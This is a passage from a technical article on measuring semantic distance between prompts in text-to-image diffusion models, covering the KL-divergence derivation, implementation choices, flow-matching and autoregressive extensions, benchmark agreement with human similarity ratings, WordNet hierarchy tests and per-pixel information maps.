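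Two sets of finished images made from the same prompt differ by chance. Comparing denoising predictions also avoids this problem, because a prompt compared with itself gives a distance of exactly zero, even from a single run. But almost any change in wording slightly alters the text embedding and therefore the predictions, so a distance above zero means very little on its own. To judge its size, a researcher can compute the same distance for rewordings that should make no difference, such as repeating an adjective.

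### Two normal distributions

To see what the integral measures, suppose each "image" is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 under one prompt and D under the other. The KL divergence between the two distributions is exactly D²/2 in either direction.

Now add noise at a constant rate b:

dx = −½ b x dt + √b dw

This shrinks each number towards zero and adds just enough noise to keep the variance at 1. At time t the two means are D e^(−bt/2) apart. The score of a normal distribution with variance 1 is its mean minus x, so the two scores also differ by D e^(−bt/2), whatever x is. The integral is then

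½ ∫₀ᵀ b D² e^(−bt) dt = (D²/2)(1 − e^(−bT))

This gives 63 per cent of the exact divergence when bT is 1 and 99.3 per cent when bT is 5. The missing part, (D²/2) e^(−bT), is the KL divergence between the two noisy distributions at time T, when their means still differ slightly.

Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023) prove in *MINDE* that, in general, the divergence between two distributions of clean images equals the integral plus any divergence that remains at time T. Their argument follows the process in the noising direction. Once the clean image is fixed, noise is added in the same way whichever prompt the image came from, so the rest of the path gives no further evidence about the prompt. The divergence between the paths therefore equals the divergence between the clean images, and running the paths backwards does not change it.

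A real sampler adds a complication, because it starts both prompts from the same noise even when their noisy distributions have not quite merged. In the example, suppose both runs start from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The run for the second prompt then ends with a mean of D(1 − e^(−bT)), slightly short of D. The table compares three divergences, each as a fraction of D²/2:

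| Amount of noising (bT) | Between the original distributions | Between the two sampling processes | Between the numbers the samplers produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.748 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

With enough noising, all three agree. Otherwise, the divergence between the processes is larger than the divergence between the final results. It can never be smaller, because by the data processing inequality, applying the same operation to two random objects cannot increase the KL divergence between them (Lu, 2026, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*). Keeping only the last image of each run is such an operation.

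The two divergences are equal when the path gives no evidence about the prompt beyond what the final image gives. Song and colleagues prove that they are equal if the scores at all noise levels come from a single distribution of images with increasing amounts of noise added, and if the noising process ends at exactly the distribution the sampler starts from. A trained denoiser meets these conditions only approximately.

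Two prompts can evoke the same mix of left-facing and right-facing horses but differ in which seeds produce which direction. The same seed can give different images under the two prompts only if the denoiser's predictions differ, so the divergence between the processes is positive even though the divergence between the evoked distributions is zero.

A small divergence between the processes is therefore stronger evidence than a large one. Lu gives an inequality that turns a KL divergence into a limit on how much probabilities can differ. If the divergence is 0.02, no kind of image can be more than 10 percentage points more likely under one prompt than under the other. A large divergence does not guarantee that the images differ.

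The divergence also depends on how much the images from each prompt vary. If both normal distributions had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the same gap between the means would give a KL divergence 100 times as large. If each prompt always gave one fixed image, the divergence would be infinite even if the two images differed only slightly. Models that produce nearly the same picture for every seed may therefore have very large divergences for changes that a person would barely notice.

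Errors in the denoiser matter less here than in other uses of the formula. Franzese and colleagues wanted to estimate the divergence between two distributions of real data, and they warn that imperfect scores can push the estimate up or down, although errors shared by both scores cancel. Liu and Soatto want to describe the model itself. Girsanov's theorem applies to whatever drift the denoiser supplies, so the divergence between the denoising processes for "tiger" and "leopard" is well defined even if the model draws tigers badly. However, with an imperfect denoiser, this divergence is no longer guaranteed to equal the divergence between the images.

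### From the formula to the code

The implementation departs from the formula in several ways, some of which matter much more than others.

In the exact formula, g(t)² sets how much each noise level counts. Liu and Soatto set g(t) to 1, which weights all levels equally, to avoid adapting the algorithm to each model's noise schedule. They liken this to the usual practice in training, where errors at all noise levels count equally.

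Song and colleagues show that the integral is a KL divergence only for certain weights. If g(t) is set to 1 in the sum but the sampler keeps its own schedule, the integral is generally not a KL divergence. Comparing predicted noise instead of scores also changes the weights, because it multiplies each squared difference by σ². The result is still a reasonable distance, but it has no fixed relation to the probabilities of different images, and Lu's inequality no longer applies to it.

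Whether the choice of weights changes the rankings depends on the prompts. For the two normal distributions above, any choice of weights gives D² times a constant, so pairs that differ only in D keep their order. Pairs that differ at different scales may change order. For example, a pair with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart and a pair with standard deviation 0.1 and means 0.1 apart both have a KL divergence of 0.5. But with a constant noise rate and a long run, equal weights on the predicted noise make the first pair about 14 times as far apart as the second. The narrow pair's difference shows up only when little noise is left, and equal weights give those moments less influence than the exact formula does.

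Fine detail in images takes shape at low noise levels, so the implemented distance may understate differences in texture compared with differences in layout. This isn't necessarily a fault if the aim is to match human judgement, but how a texture change ranks against a layout change depends partly on weights that Liu and Soatto chose for convenience.

Liu and Soatto use a guidance scale of 7.5, so the guided prediction is the prediction without the prompt plus 7.5 times the change that the prompt makes. Subtracting the guided predictions for two prompts at the same noisy image cancels the part without a prompt. The difference is 7.5 times what it would be without guidance, and its square is 56.25 times as large, but a constant factor cannot change any ranking.

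But guidance also changes which noisy images the runs pass through, and this effect differs from prompt to prompt. The distance therefore describes how the prompts differ along guided runs. Guidance could reverse the ranking of two pairs of prompts if one pair differs mostly on images that guided runs seldom reach.

Guidance also breaks the condition under which the divergence between processes equals the divergence between images. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) explains why. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images, and the prompt has a probability of 0.9 given one of them and 0.1 given the other. Strengthening the prompt's influence on the clean images means raising each probability to the power 7.5 and then averaging, which gives about 0.23. Guidance works on the noisy image, so it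 averages first, to 0.5, and then takes the power, which gives about 0.006. Because of this mismatch, the guided predictions at different noise levels do not correspond to adding noise to any single distribution of images. The exact formula would still give the divergence between two guided stochastic processes, but that would be only an upper bound on the divergence between their final images, and possibly a loose one.

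The derivation assumes that every step adds fresh noise, but Liu and Soatto generate their runs with the LMS scheduler, which adds none after the start. From the same starting noise, each prompt therefore produces one fixed path, and if the two paths differ at all, the KL divergence between them is infinite. The code estimates the formula for noisy runs using points from noise-free ones.

With exact scores and no guidance, the comparison could use runs with or without added noise. For every stochastic differential equation (SDE), Song and colleagues describe a deterministic equation that gives the same distribution of noisy images at every time. But Pfrommer and colleagues cite a proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that guided sampling produces different distributions with added noise (DDPM) and without it (DDIM). Liu and Soatto accept this sort of dependence on the sampler, since they hold that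 meaning belongs to the whole generative process. They point out that prompts would have no meaning if a well-trained model were used with a sampler that chose its output at random.

The code replaces the integral with an average over ten noise levels. This makes the result coarser, but the error is familiar and easy to check by using more levels. It affects the size of the distances more than their order.

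**Distances in the compressed grid.** Liu and Soatto compare predictions on Stable Diffusion's compressed grid, before decoding. This would be nearly harmless for an exact KL divergence. Both prompts' outputs go through the same decoder, so the divergence between the pixel images cannot exceed the one on the grid. Franzese and colleagues prove that the two are equal if encoding and decoding lose no information, but their proof covers only the exact divergence. An equally weighted distance also depends on how the grid scales its numbers, which is another reason not to compare raw distances across models with different decoders.

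To get the true divergence between processes, one could restore the weights, use a sampler that adds noise, and take many more steps. For most comparisons, it is enough to rank pairs by the published distance and check that the ranking holds at another guidance setting.

### Cost and robustness

One Monte Carlo step takes about 2 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. With ten sampling steps, there are 20 half-finished images to assess. Each image needs three predictions, one under each prompt and one without a prompt to guide the run, so the total is at least 60 passes through the denoiser.

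This is quick for one pair, but the total time grows with the number of pairs. A hundred prompts form 4,950 pairs, which would take nearly 3 hours at one Monte Carlo step each and almost 14 hours at five. Finished images are easier to reuse, so someone who generates 20 for each prompt can compare all the pairs with little further work.

Liu and Soatto tested their choices on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They used about 1,500 pairs and measured the rank correlation between their distances and the ratings, with the sign arranged so that agreement is positive and multiplied by 100. Changing the number of denoising steps made little difference:

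| Denoising steps | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings | 70.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

The number of Monte Carlo steps mattered just as little. Between one and five, the correlation varied by about 0.77 points.

The choice of noise levels mattered more. Using only the first prediction, made on pure noise, gave a correlation of 55.8, and using only the last gave 64.9. An equal average over all ten levels did better than any single level or any average over only part of the run. This supports comparing the whole process. However, these tests only included or excluded noise levels and did not compare equal weights with the exact ones, so they do not show how the levels should be weighted. Averaging over runs from both prompts gave 70.3, slightly better than the 69.1 from using runs from only one.

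Liu and Soatto also report fairly consistent results for other versions of Stable Diffusion, including Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

All these tests measure agreement over a large collection of pairs, where errors in individual distances partly cancel. A single run may therefore be enough to rank 1,500 varied pairs but still give an unreliable distance for one pair. STS-B also ranges from unrelated sentences to paraphrases, so most of its pairs are easier to order than rewordings of one request. To measure the distance for a particular pair, it is better to run the algorithm with many seeds and report how much the distance varies across them.

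### Flow-matching models

Many newer models use flow matching, a way of training that mixes each image with noise in changing proportions. At time t, between 0 and 1, the noisy image is

x_t = (1 − t) × image + t × noise

The network learns a velocity, the direction and speed at which x_t moves as t changes. To generate an image, the model follows this velocity back from noise. According to *BEM* (2026), both FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 learned this way, so Liu and Soatto had already gone beyond the type of model they derived their method for when they tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

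The network's output now needs conversion. *ALICE* (2026), which estimates how strongly two variables depend on each other, supplies the necessary formula. For the straight-line mixture above, the gap between two scores is (1 − t)/t times the gap between the two velocities, apart from the sign. The KL divergence between two distributions of images is then

KL = ∫₀¹ ((1 − t)/t) × average of ‖v₁ − v₂‖² dt

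where v₁ and v₂ are the velocities under the two prompts, and the average runs over noisy images from the first. For the two normal distributions this gives exactly D²/2. Nothing is missing this time, because at t = 1 the mixture is pure noise.

Putting velocities into Algorithm 1 with equal weights would give a very different measure from the exact formula. The exact formula weights a velocity gap by 9 at t = 0.1, near the end of generation, and by 0.11 at t = 0.9, near the start, which is an 81-fold difference. Yan and colleagues note that no single exact factor converts velocities to scores for all schedulers, so a researcher has to use the factor for the model's own scheduler.

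Flow-matching models usually run without added noise, which brings back the problem of infinite divergence between paths. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, needed randomness to train such models with reinforcement learning. They derived an SDE that adds noise at each step and corrects the drift, so that the noisy images at each step have the same distribution as they would without the added noise. They could then choose how much noise to add by setting a parameter, a.

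For two prompts and very short steps, their formula for the divergence at each step makes the divergence between the noisy processes ½(a/2 + 1/a)² times the exact divergence between the images. This factor is 1 when a is √2, about 1.13 when a is 1, and about 50 when a is 0.1. It grows without limit as a, and with it the sampler's noise, approaches zero. The images are the same for every a, so the extra divergence comes entirely from how the sampler reaches them. Since the factor is the same at every noise level, it doesn't change rankings, at least while the model's velocities are accurate.

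One could also keep the deterministic sampler and calculate the divergence between its final images, but squared velocity gaps are not enough. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) includes another term, which measures how much the difference between the two velocities spreads nearby images apart or squeezes them together. This term takes a lot of computation for large images, and *Value Gradient Guidance* leaves it out of training, assuming that it stays small.

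Algorithm 1 is harder to apply to models distilled to generate an image in one step. These models produce no half-finished images, so the algorithm can only compare their outputs for the same starting noise. Those outputs are finished images, not scores, so the distance between them is no longer linked to KL divergence. It can also be large even when the two prompts evoke the same distribution.

### Autoregressive image models

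An autoregressive image model builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, small coded pieces that it chooses one at a time. A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. Liu and Soatto suggest extending their definition to other kinds of image generator but leave this to future research.

The derivation would be easier for an autoregressive model than for a diffusion model. An autoregressive model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the derivation doesn't need a score, an SDE or Girsanov's theorem. A researcher would generate an image under y₁, then calculate the KL divergence at each position between the next-token probabilities under y₁ and under y₂, given the same earlier tokens. The sum over all positions, averaged over many images, is the exact KL divergence between the two distributions of token sequences. Doing the same with images generated under y₂ and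 adding the two results gives the Jeffreys divergence.

The gap between the process and its result is also smaller, since the token sequence is the whole path and the decoder uses only that sequence to produce the picture. The divergence could still overstate the difference between the pictures if many sequences decode to nearly the same picture, for instance when a patch of grass has several interchangeable codes.

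Many programs use a sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens before choosing one. If a token remains possible under one prompt but not under the other, the KL divergence becomes infinite. The simplest solution is to calculate the divergence from the full probabilities. The result then describes the model without that setting, so it does not quite describe the images users see.

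## Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Nobody knows the true distances between a model's concepts, but researchers can instead check measured distances against human judgements of similarity. If a method puts two sentences close together whenever people call them similar, that is some evidence that the method measures meaning.

Liu and Soatto tested how well their distance agrees with human judgements of similarity, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, their distance scored 65.4. CLIP's text embeddings, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes as input, scored 67.0.

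### The benchmarks

Most of the ratings come from Semantic Textual Similarity (STS), a competition held every year from 2012. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives examples for the competition's scale of 0 to 5. Two sentences get a 5 if they mean the same thing, as when one describes a bird bathing in a sink and the other a "birdie" washing itself in a water basin. Sentences about a woman playing the violin and a young lady enjoying the guitar get a 1, because only the topic is the same. Sentences about a dog running through snow and a racing driver in mud get a 0. Each pair's score is the average of five people's ratings.

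Liu and Soatto used the STS sets from 2012 to 2016, the STS Benchmark (STS-B), which reuses pairs from several years, and a separate collection, SICK-R. For SICK-R, ten people rated the relatedness of each pair on a five-point scale. Relatedness is a looser idea than similarity. Cer and colleagues point out that "night" and "day" are closely related but not very similar.

To compare distances with ratings, Liu and Soatto used Spearman correlation, which looks only at order. It ranks the n pairs once by human rating and once by the method, takes the difference d between each pair's two ranks, and computes

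ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If a method orders four pairs as people do except for swapping the middle two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 on the scale used here. (The formula assumes no ties. With ties, one computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks.)

A rank-based measure suits these distances because their absolute size depends on arbitrary choices such as the guidance scale. The competition used Pearson correlation, which also depends on how close the relation between scores and ratings is to a straight line, so its published results aren't directly comparable with Liu and Soatto's.

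### How the image-based distance scored

The table gives averages over the seven sets.

| Method | What it compares | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE-BERT | Vectors from a text model trained to make sentences comparable | 76.3 |
| CLIP | Text embeddings | 67.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | The texts with which a language model might continue each sentence | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Denoising predictions | 65.4 |
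| BERT | Averages of a text model's word vectors | 54.8 |

The image-based distance comes close to CLIP and LLaMA-33B, beats plain BERT by more than ten points, and trails SimCSE by about as much. This is a good result for a model trained to generate images. But these baselines date from 2018 to 2023, so the table doesn't show how the distance compares with current text models.

Some much simpler methods also do fairly well. Cer and colleagues got a Pearson correlation of 70.0 on the 1,500 development pairs of STS-B by averaging word2vec vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Liu and Soatto's distance reached 70.3 on a set of about that size, though this was a Spearman correlation. The word2vec average fell to 56.5 on the STS-B test pairs, so a method's score can depend a good deal on which pairs are used.

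Liu and Soatto also tried simpler versions of their distance. A version that used runs from only one of the two prompts, which gives a KL divergence in one direction, scored 64.0. Using only the last denoising step gave a score of 56.9, and using only the first gave 53.0. The worst version, at 51.3, measured the distance between the two finished outputs point by point on the compressed grid, without comparing predictions.

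An example shows why this last version does badly. Suppose an image is a row of ten cells and a dog is two bright cells, each with the value 1. In one image the dog fills cells 3 and 4, and in another it fills cells 5 and 6. The squared distance between the two images is 4, but the squared distance from either of them to an empty row is only 2, so each image is further from the other image of the dog than from an image with no dog.

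Averaging over many seeds doesn't fix this, because the average squared distance between two independently generated images is the squared distance between the two prompts' average images plus the variance of each prompt's images. A vague sentence with varied images will therefore seem far from every other sentence, including its own paraphrase. Starting both runs from the same noise doesn't help much, because STS sentences often differ in subject, verb and setting, so the compositions differ too. The full distance avoids the problem because it compares predictions for the same half-finished image.

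Liu and Soatto also measured distances between single words and used them to group the words. Dog breeds clustered together, as did marine animals and verbs. This result is encouraging, but the test is weak. Pictures of marine animals tend to show water and pictures of dogs don't, so a method that compared only backgrounds might separate the two groups just as well.

### How much of the test comes from image captions

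Many of the benchmark sentences describe pictures, which ought to favour a measure based on pictures. Merkx and Frank (2019), in *Learning semantic sentence representations from visually grounded language without lexical knowledge*, list the sources of the yearly sets and of SICK, and Cer and colleagues give the sources of STS-B:

| Set | Pairs | Descriptions of images or videos | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
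| STS 2012 | 3,108 | 750 | 24% |
| STS 2013 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% |
| STS 2014 | 3,750 | 750 | 20% |
| STS 2015 | 3,000 | 750 | 25% |
| STS 2016 | 1,186 | 0 | 0% |
| STS-B (development pairs) | 1,500 | 625 | 42% |
| SICK-R | about 10,000 | all, some of them altered | 100% |

Each set counts equally in the average, whatever its size, so descriptions of images and videos make up about 30 per cent of the final score. The rest includes news, forum posts, dictionary definitions and student answers.

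There is some evidence that training on captions helps on exactly these pairs. Merkx and Frank trained a sentence encoder only on captioned photographs, once with 6,000 photographs and once with about 113,000. The larger collection gave significantly better results on only three of 26 tests: the video descriptions from 2012, the image descriptions from 2014, and SICK-R. It gave significantly worse results on six others. Similarly, *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018) reports that adding training sentences, most of them image captions, to a model trained on Reddit discussions raised its score on the caption pairs of STS-B by about 8 per cent.

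Stable Diffusion and CLIP both learned from captioned images, so the comparison between those two is fair. The comparison with BERT and LLaMA-33B probably gives Stable Diffusion an advantage. Separate correlations for captions and for everything else would show how large that advantage is.

The advantage can't explain the whole score, though. Merkx and Frank's encoder also did well on transcripts of the European Parliament, which have little visual content. They attribute this to the paired sentences, which shared many words and which people rated as fairly similar. Their encoder was weak on dictionary definitions and forum questions. Its training data contained no questions, and words such as "intent" are hard to show in a photograph.

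Shared wording alone predicts human ratings fairly well in these tests. In the 2017 competition, a baseline that only checked which words two sentences shared reached an average correlation of 53.7 with human ratings (Pearson again, and partly on translated sentences). A distance computed from images could also partly reflect shared wording, because sentences that share words also have similar text embeddings.

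### What agreement with people can validate

A correlation with human ratings tests the method and the model together. It is high when the method measures the model's concepts correctly and those concepts also resemble ours. If the model's concepts are unlike ours, an accurate method should produce similarity scores that differ from human ratings.

Marwood and colleagues got pictures of the musician Drake from Stable Diffusion for the word "drake". People who know the word would rate "a photo of a drake" and "a photo of a male duck" as nearly equivalent. A method faithful to the model would put these prompts far apart, so it would correlate less well with the ratings than a method that wrongly put them close together.

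Agreement with human judgements can also come from the text encoder. The text embeddings that steer the denoiser already score 67.0. Even a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so a denoiser that had learned nothing about images might preserve some of that agreement. A useful control would be to run the same algorithm on an untrained denoiser with the text encoder unchanged. Only agreement above the control's score would be evidence about what the denoiser had learned.

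A high benchmark score can hide very bad errors on individual pairs, because errors partly cancel in the average. In the 2017 competition, people rated the similarity of "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" at 1.8 out of 5. Four of five leading systems rated it between 4.6 and 5.0, although all five had correlations above 80 on the English track. The sentences use almost the same words, and most of the systems' scores didn't reflect who was carrying whom.

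The ratings are more informative about the choice of method. Liu and Soatto's full distance scored 65.4 and the direct comparison of outputs 51.3 on the same model and sentences, so the model's odd concepts can't explain the gap. If Stable Diffusion's concepts are at least roughly human, which seems likely for everyday scenes, the full distance is the better measure of them. However, someone who keeps choosing the version that agrees best with people will end up with a method that makes models look human.

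A cleaner test would change the model in a known way. One could retrain it until "leopard" produced striped cats, then check whether the distance between "leopard" and "tiger" fell. Having made the change, the experimenter would know the right answer without human ratings.

Liu and Soatto list abstract expressions, such as "imaginary numbers", and ambiguous wording as limits of their method. For example, "chips" and "fries" mean the same food in Britain but different foods in America. A person rating a pair of sentences sees both and can choose the reading that fits. The text-to-image model gets each prompt separately, so its images of "chips" may mix both foods, in proportions that depend on its training captions.

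### Checking against a known hierarchy

Similarity ratings have no direction, but many relations between concepts do. Every tiger is an animal, for example, but most animals aren't tigers. One-directional divergences can reflect this. Suppose "animal" produces tigers a tenth of the time, and those tigers look just like the ones that "tiger" produces. The KL divergence from "tiger" to "animal" is then ln 10, or about 2.3. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because "animal" sometimes produces horses and "tiger" never does.

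WordNet, a lexical database of English, links tens of thousands of concepts to broader and narrower ones. Its entries, called synsets, are groups of words that share one meaning. A broader synset is a hypernym of the narrower ones below it, which are its hyponyms. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, used WordNet to test whether a model's images of a broad concept show instances of that concept, and how many kinds they show.

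They started from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, each of which is a WordNet synset, and collected every broader synset above them. For each of these they generated 32 images from a prompt such as "An image of a dog." An ImageNet classifier then gave each image x a probability p(c|x) for every category c. The In-Subtree Probability (ISP) of a synset s is the total probability of the categories below it, averaged over the images:

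ISP(s) = average over x of Σ p(c|x), for all categories c below s

If the classifier assigns a picture of a "dog" probabilities of 60 per cent for husky, 30 per cent for beagle and 10 per cent for cat, that picture contributes 0.9, the sum for the two dog breeds.

The second metric, the Subtree Coverage Score (SCS), measures variety. For each image, it computes the KL divergence of the classifier's probabilities over only the categories below s from the average of those probabilities over all images of s. If "dog" had just two breeds, and half the images clearly showed one and half the other, the score would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The score would be zero if every image showed the same breed, or if every image showed an even blend of the two.

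The table gives the averages over all synsets, divided by the highest possible value.

| Model | ISP | SCS |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Latent Diffusion | 0.217 | 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.329 | 0.256 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.297 | 0.233 |
| unCLIP (an open version) | 0.352 | 0.194 |

The open version of unCLIP stayed within the concept most often but showed less variety than either version of Stable Diffusion. Results also differed greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. GLIDE was near the bottom overall but had the highest ISP of the five models for birds and fruit, and by far the lowest for clothing.

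Individual low scores are more useful to someone studying concepts. Some revealed words that the models had hardly learned, such as "phalanger" (a marsupial) and "oscine" (a songbird). Others revealed words that the models had learned in only one sense, such as "convertible" and "landing". A low SCS showed that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only one variety of Belgian sheepdog, the groenendael.

For the stronger models, a concept's frequency in training captions explained little of the variation in ISP. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rank correlation between frequency and ISP was at most 0.06. The text encoder mattered more. ISP tended to be higher when CLIP placed a concept close to its hyponyms, with a correlation of about 0.40.

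The classifier limits what these scores can measure because it only has labels for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. These include two of the four varieties of Belgian sheepdog, so if a model drew one of the other two, the classifier would have no correct label for it. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin also warn that models with a CLIP text encoder may get inflated scores because of their link to ImageNet data.

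Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025), in *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, replaced the classifier with CLIP so that they could test any WordNet concept. They compared 11 image generators and one system that retrieved pictures from Wikimedia Commons. The test had 3,370 items, half from WordNet and half proposed by a language model as possible additions to it.

Three of their nine metrics use CLIP to compare the image with the concept's own name, with its hypernyms, and with its cohyponyms, the concepts that share a parent with it. A fourth, specificity, divides the first similarity by the third:

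specificity = similarity to the concept / average similarity to its cohyponyms

This version comes from the appendix and fits the reported values, whereas the main text puts the hypernyms in the numerator. An image of a husky that could equally well depict any working dog scores close to 1.

The best system depended on the metric. People preferred FLUX and Playground-v2, but SDXL-Turbo came first on all three CLIP similarities. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people ranked near the bottom, was joint first on specificity at 1.23, while FLUX scored only 1.17. People were judging image quality as well as meaning, so they could prefer an attractive but generic picture.

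Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that their CLIP metrics agree with human judgement because other researchers had already validated CLIP similarity. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin give a reason to doubt this. They had people choose between images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from three alternatives, for 20 concepts, and tested how well different scores predicted the choices. The rank correlations with people's choices were 0.41, 0.63 and 0.63 for ISP, and −0.63, −0.10 and 0.59 for CLIP similarity. In the first comparison, the concepts where CLIP similarity scored a model higher tended to be those where people chose it less often.

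Moskvoretskii and colleagues had both people and a GPT-4 model choose between pairs of images. The resulting rankings of the 12 systems had a correlation of about 0.9, but the individual choices were uncorrelated, largely because the GPT-4 model tended to pick whichever image came first. With enough comparisons, that bias averaged out of the model's ranking.

All the generators had trouble with abstract concepts, and some wrote words into the picture instead of depicting anything. Kandinsky 3 drew monsters for rare animal names. The most serious failures came near the bottom of the hierarchy, where models tended to draw the parent concept without the features that distinguish the child. The image-based distance between such a child and its parent is likely to be close to zero, even if people consider the two concepts very different.

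## Locating a difference within an image

The distance based on denoising adds up the squared differences between two prompts' predictions over every position on the compressed grid. The total can't show whether the prompts differ in the animal's coat or in the grass behind it, but researchers can check which positions contribute most. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each position covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Researchers can also decode the two predictions into pictures and compare them by eye.

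### Cross-denoising

The pictures of the snow leopard and the Bengal tiger come from a procedure one could call cross-denoising. For each half-finished image, Liu and Soatto decoded the denoiser's prediction under each prompt and set the two pictures side by side.

Both predictions start from the same noisy image, so the animal keeps its pose and most of the remaining difference comes from the prompts. This makes the change between spots and stripes easy to see.

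The distance and the pictures come from the same pairs of predictions, but the pictures can make the distance look larger or smaller than it is. To get a clean picture from a noisy one, the program subtracts σ times the predicted noise and divides the result by a, where σ and a are the strengths of the noise and the image in the noisy picture. A gap between two noise predictions therefore becomes a gap σ/a times as large between the clean pictures. If σ/a is 5 early in the run and 0.2 near the end, the same gap between predictions makes the early pictures differ 25 times as much as the late ones.

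The two directions can also give different results. With the prompt "Bag of Fries", the rounded shapes in a half-finished image of a bag of chips became sharper and more rectangular. With the prompt "Bag of Chips", a half-finished image of a bag of fries still looked like fries. This is consistent with only "chips" being ambiguous. The Jeffreys divergence hides this asymmetry because it adds the two directions together.

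In another example, "Merlion" produced Singapore's mascot, while "Mermaid Lion" produced a mermaid with hair like a lion's mane. These pictures are easy to understand, but they are only illustrations, because Liu and Soatto did not count how often other seeds gave the same changes.

### Pointwise information

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, measure how strongly a prompt is connected to one particular image. They add noise to the image and have the denoiser estimate that noise with and without the prompt. If the prompt fits the image, it should make the estimate more accurate. For a perfect denoiser, the total improvement over all noise levels gives the pointwise information exactly:

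log p(x|y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ average of [‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α|y)‖²] dα

Here x is the image, y is the prompt, and ε is the added noise. x_α is the noisy image, α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of ε. The average is over many random draws of noise.

Suppose a model draws red and white roses equally often without a prompt, but draws red ones 90 per cent of the time for the prompt "a Valentine's rose". A red rose then has pointwise information of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A white rose has ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, which is negative because the prompt makes white roses less likely. The average over the prompt's images is 0.37, which is the KL divergence from the prompted distribution to the unprompted one.

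Kong and colleagues also use a second version, which compares the two estimates directly:

½ ∫ average of ‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α|y)‖² dα

With a perfect denoiser, this has the same average (0.37 for the roses) and varies less from one noise sample to the next. But it can't be negative, so even the white rose gets a positive value. It measures how much the prompt changes the estimate, whether or not the change is an improvement.

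Both formulas contain squared lengths, so they split into one term per grid position. For position j, the second version is

iⱼ = ½ ∫ average of (ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α|y))ⱼ² dα

Kong and colleagues display these values as a heat map over the image. The denoiser uses the whole noisy image to estimate the noise at each position, so a bright patch doesn't necessarily identify the word on its own.

Two prompts can be compared in the same way. Subtracting the first formula for y₂ from the one for y₁ cancels the estimate without a prompt and leaves

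log p(x|y₁) − log p(x|y₂) = ½ ∫ average of [‖ε − ε̂(x_α|y₂)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α|y₁)‖²] dα

A map of this difference is positive where y₁ helps the denoiser more and negative where y₂ does. For a picture of a snow leopard, the largest positive values are likely to be on the coat.

To study a single word, Kong and colleagues compare the caption with and without that word. This gives the word's conditional information, which is what it adds to the rest of the caption. In one photograph, the word "airplane" by itself highlighted the aircraft, but it added almost nothing to a caption that already contained "turboprop".

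### Does a highlighted word matter?

Kong and colleagues tested their measure on Stable Diffusion 2.1, without guidance. In the first test, the model had to choose between a picture's correct caption and one with its words in the wrong places. They took the model's choice to be the caption with the highest value on the second version of the measure, which is never negative. For comparison, they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1.

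| Captions differ in | Chance (%) | OpenCLIP (%) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object has which attribute | 50 | 64.6 | 72.0 |
| Which object is on which side of a relation | 50 | 51.4 | 69.1 |
| Word order (COCO captions) | 20 | 32.8 | 40.1 |
| Word order (Flickr30k captions) | 20 | 40.5 | 49.3 |

Stable Diffusion was right 84 per cent of the time for the relation "wearing", but only 51 per cent for "to the left of" and 49 per cent for "to the right of", which is no better than guessing. Left and right make up almost two thirds of the relation test, so the 69.1 per cent must be an average that counts each relation equally.

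Part of the advantage over OpenCLIP may come from the scoring. The second version scores a caption higher the more it changes the denoiser's estimate, and an ordinary sentence might change it more than a scrambled one whatever the picture shows. Scoring the same captions against unrelated pictures would test this.

Kong and colleagues then checked whether the maps highlighted the right objects, using 6,927 pairs of photographs and captions. They divided the overlap between the highlighted area and the object's outline by the total area the two covered. The conditional information maps scored 33 per cent. Attention maps, which show where the denoiser draws on each word, scored 35 per cent, and a combination of the two methods scored 43 per cent. Highlighting the whole picture would have scored 15 per cent.

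An object's outline is an imperfect standard for these maps, because an animal's face may be more useful for identifying it than its flank is, and a vapour trail can help identify an aircraft without being part of it.

Changing the prompt is a better test of whether a word matters. Kong and colleagues took 100 real photographs with captions and ran a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that leads to each photograph. They then ran the sampler forwards from that noise with one word removed from the caption. With the full caption, the sampler nearly reproduced the original photograph, so they could attribute larger changes to the missing word.

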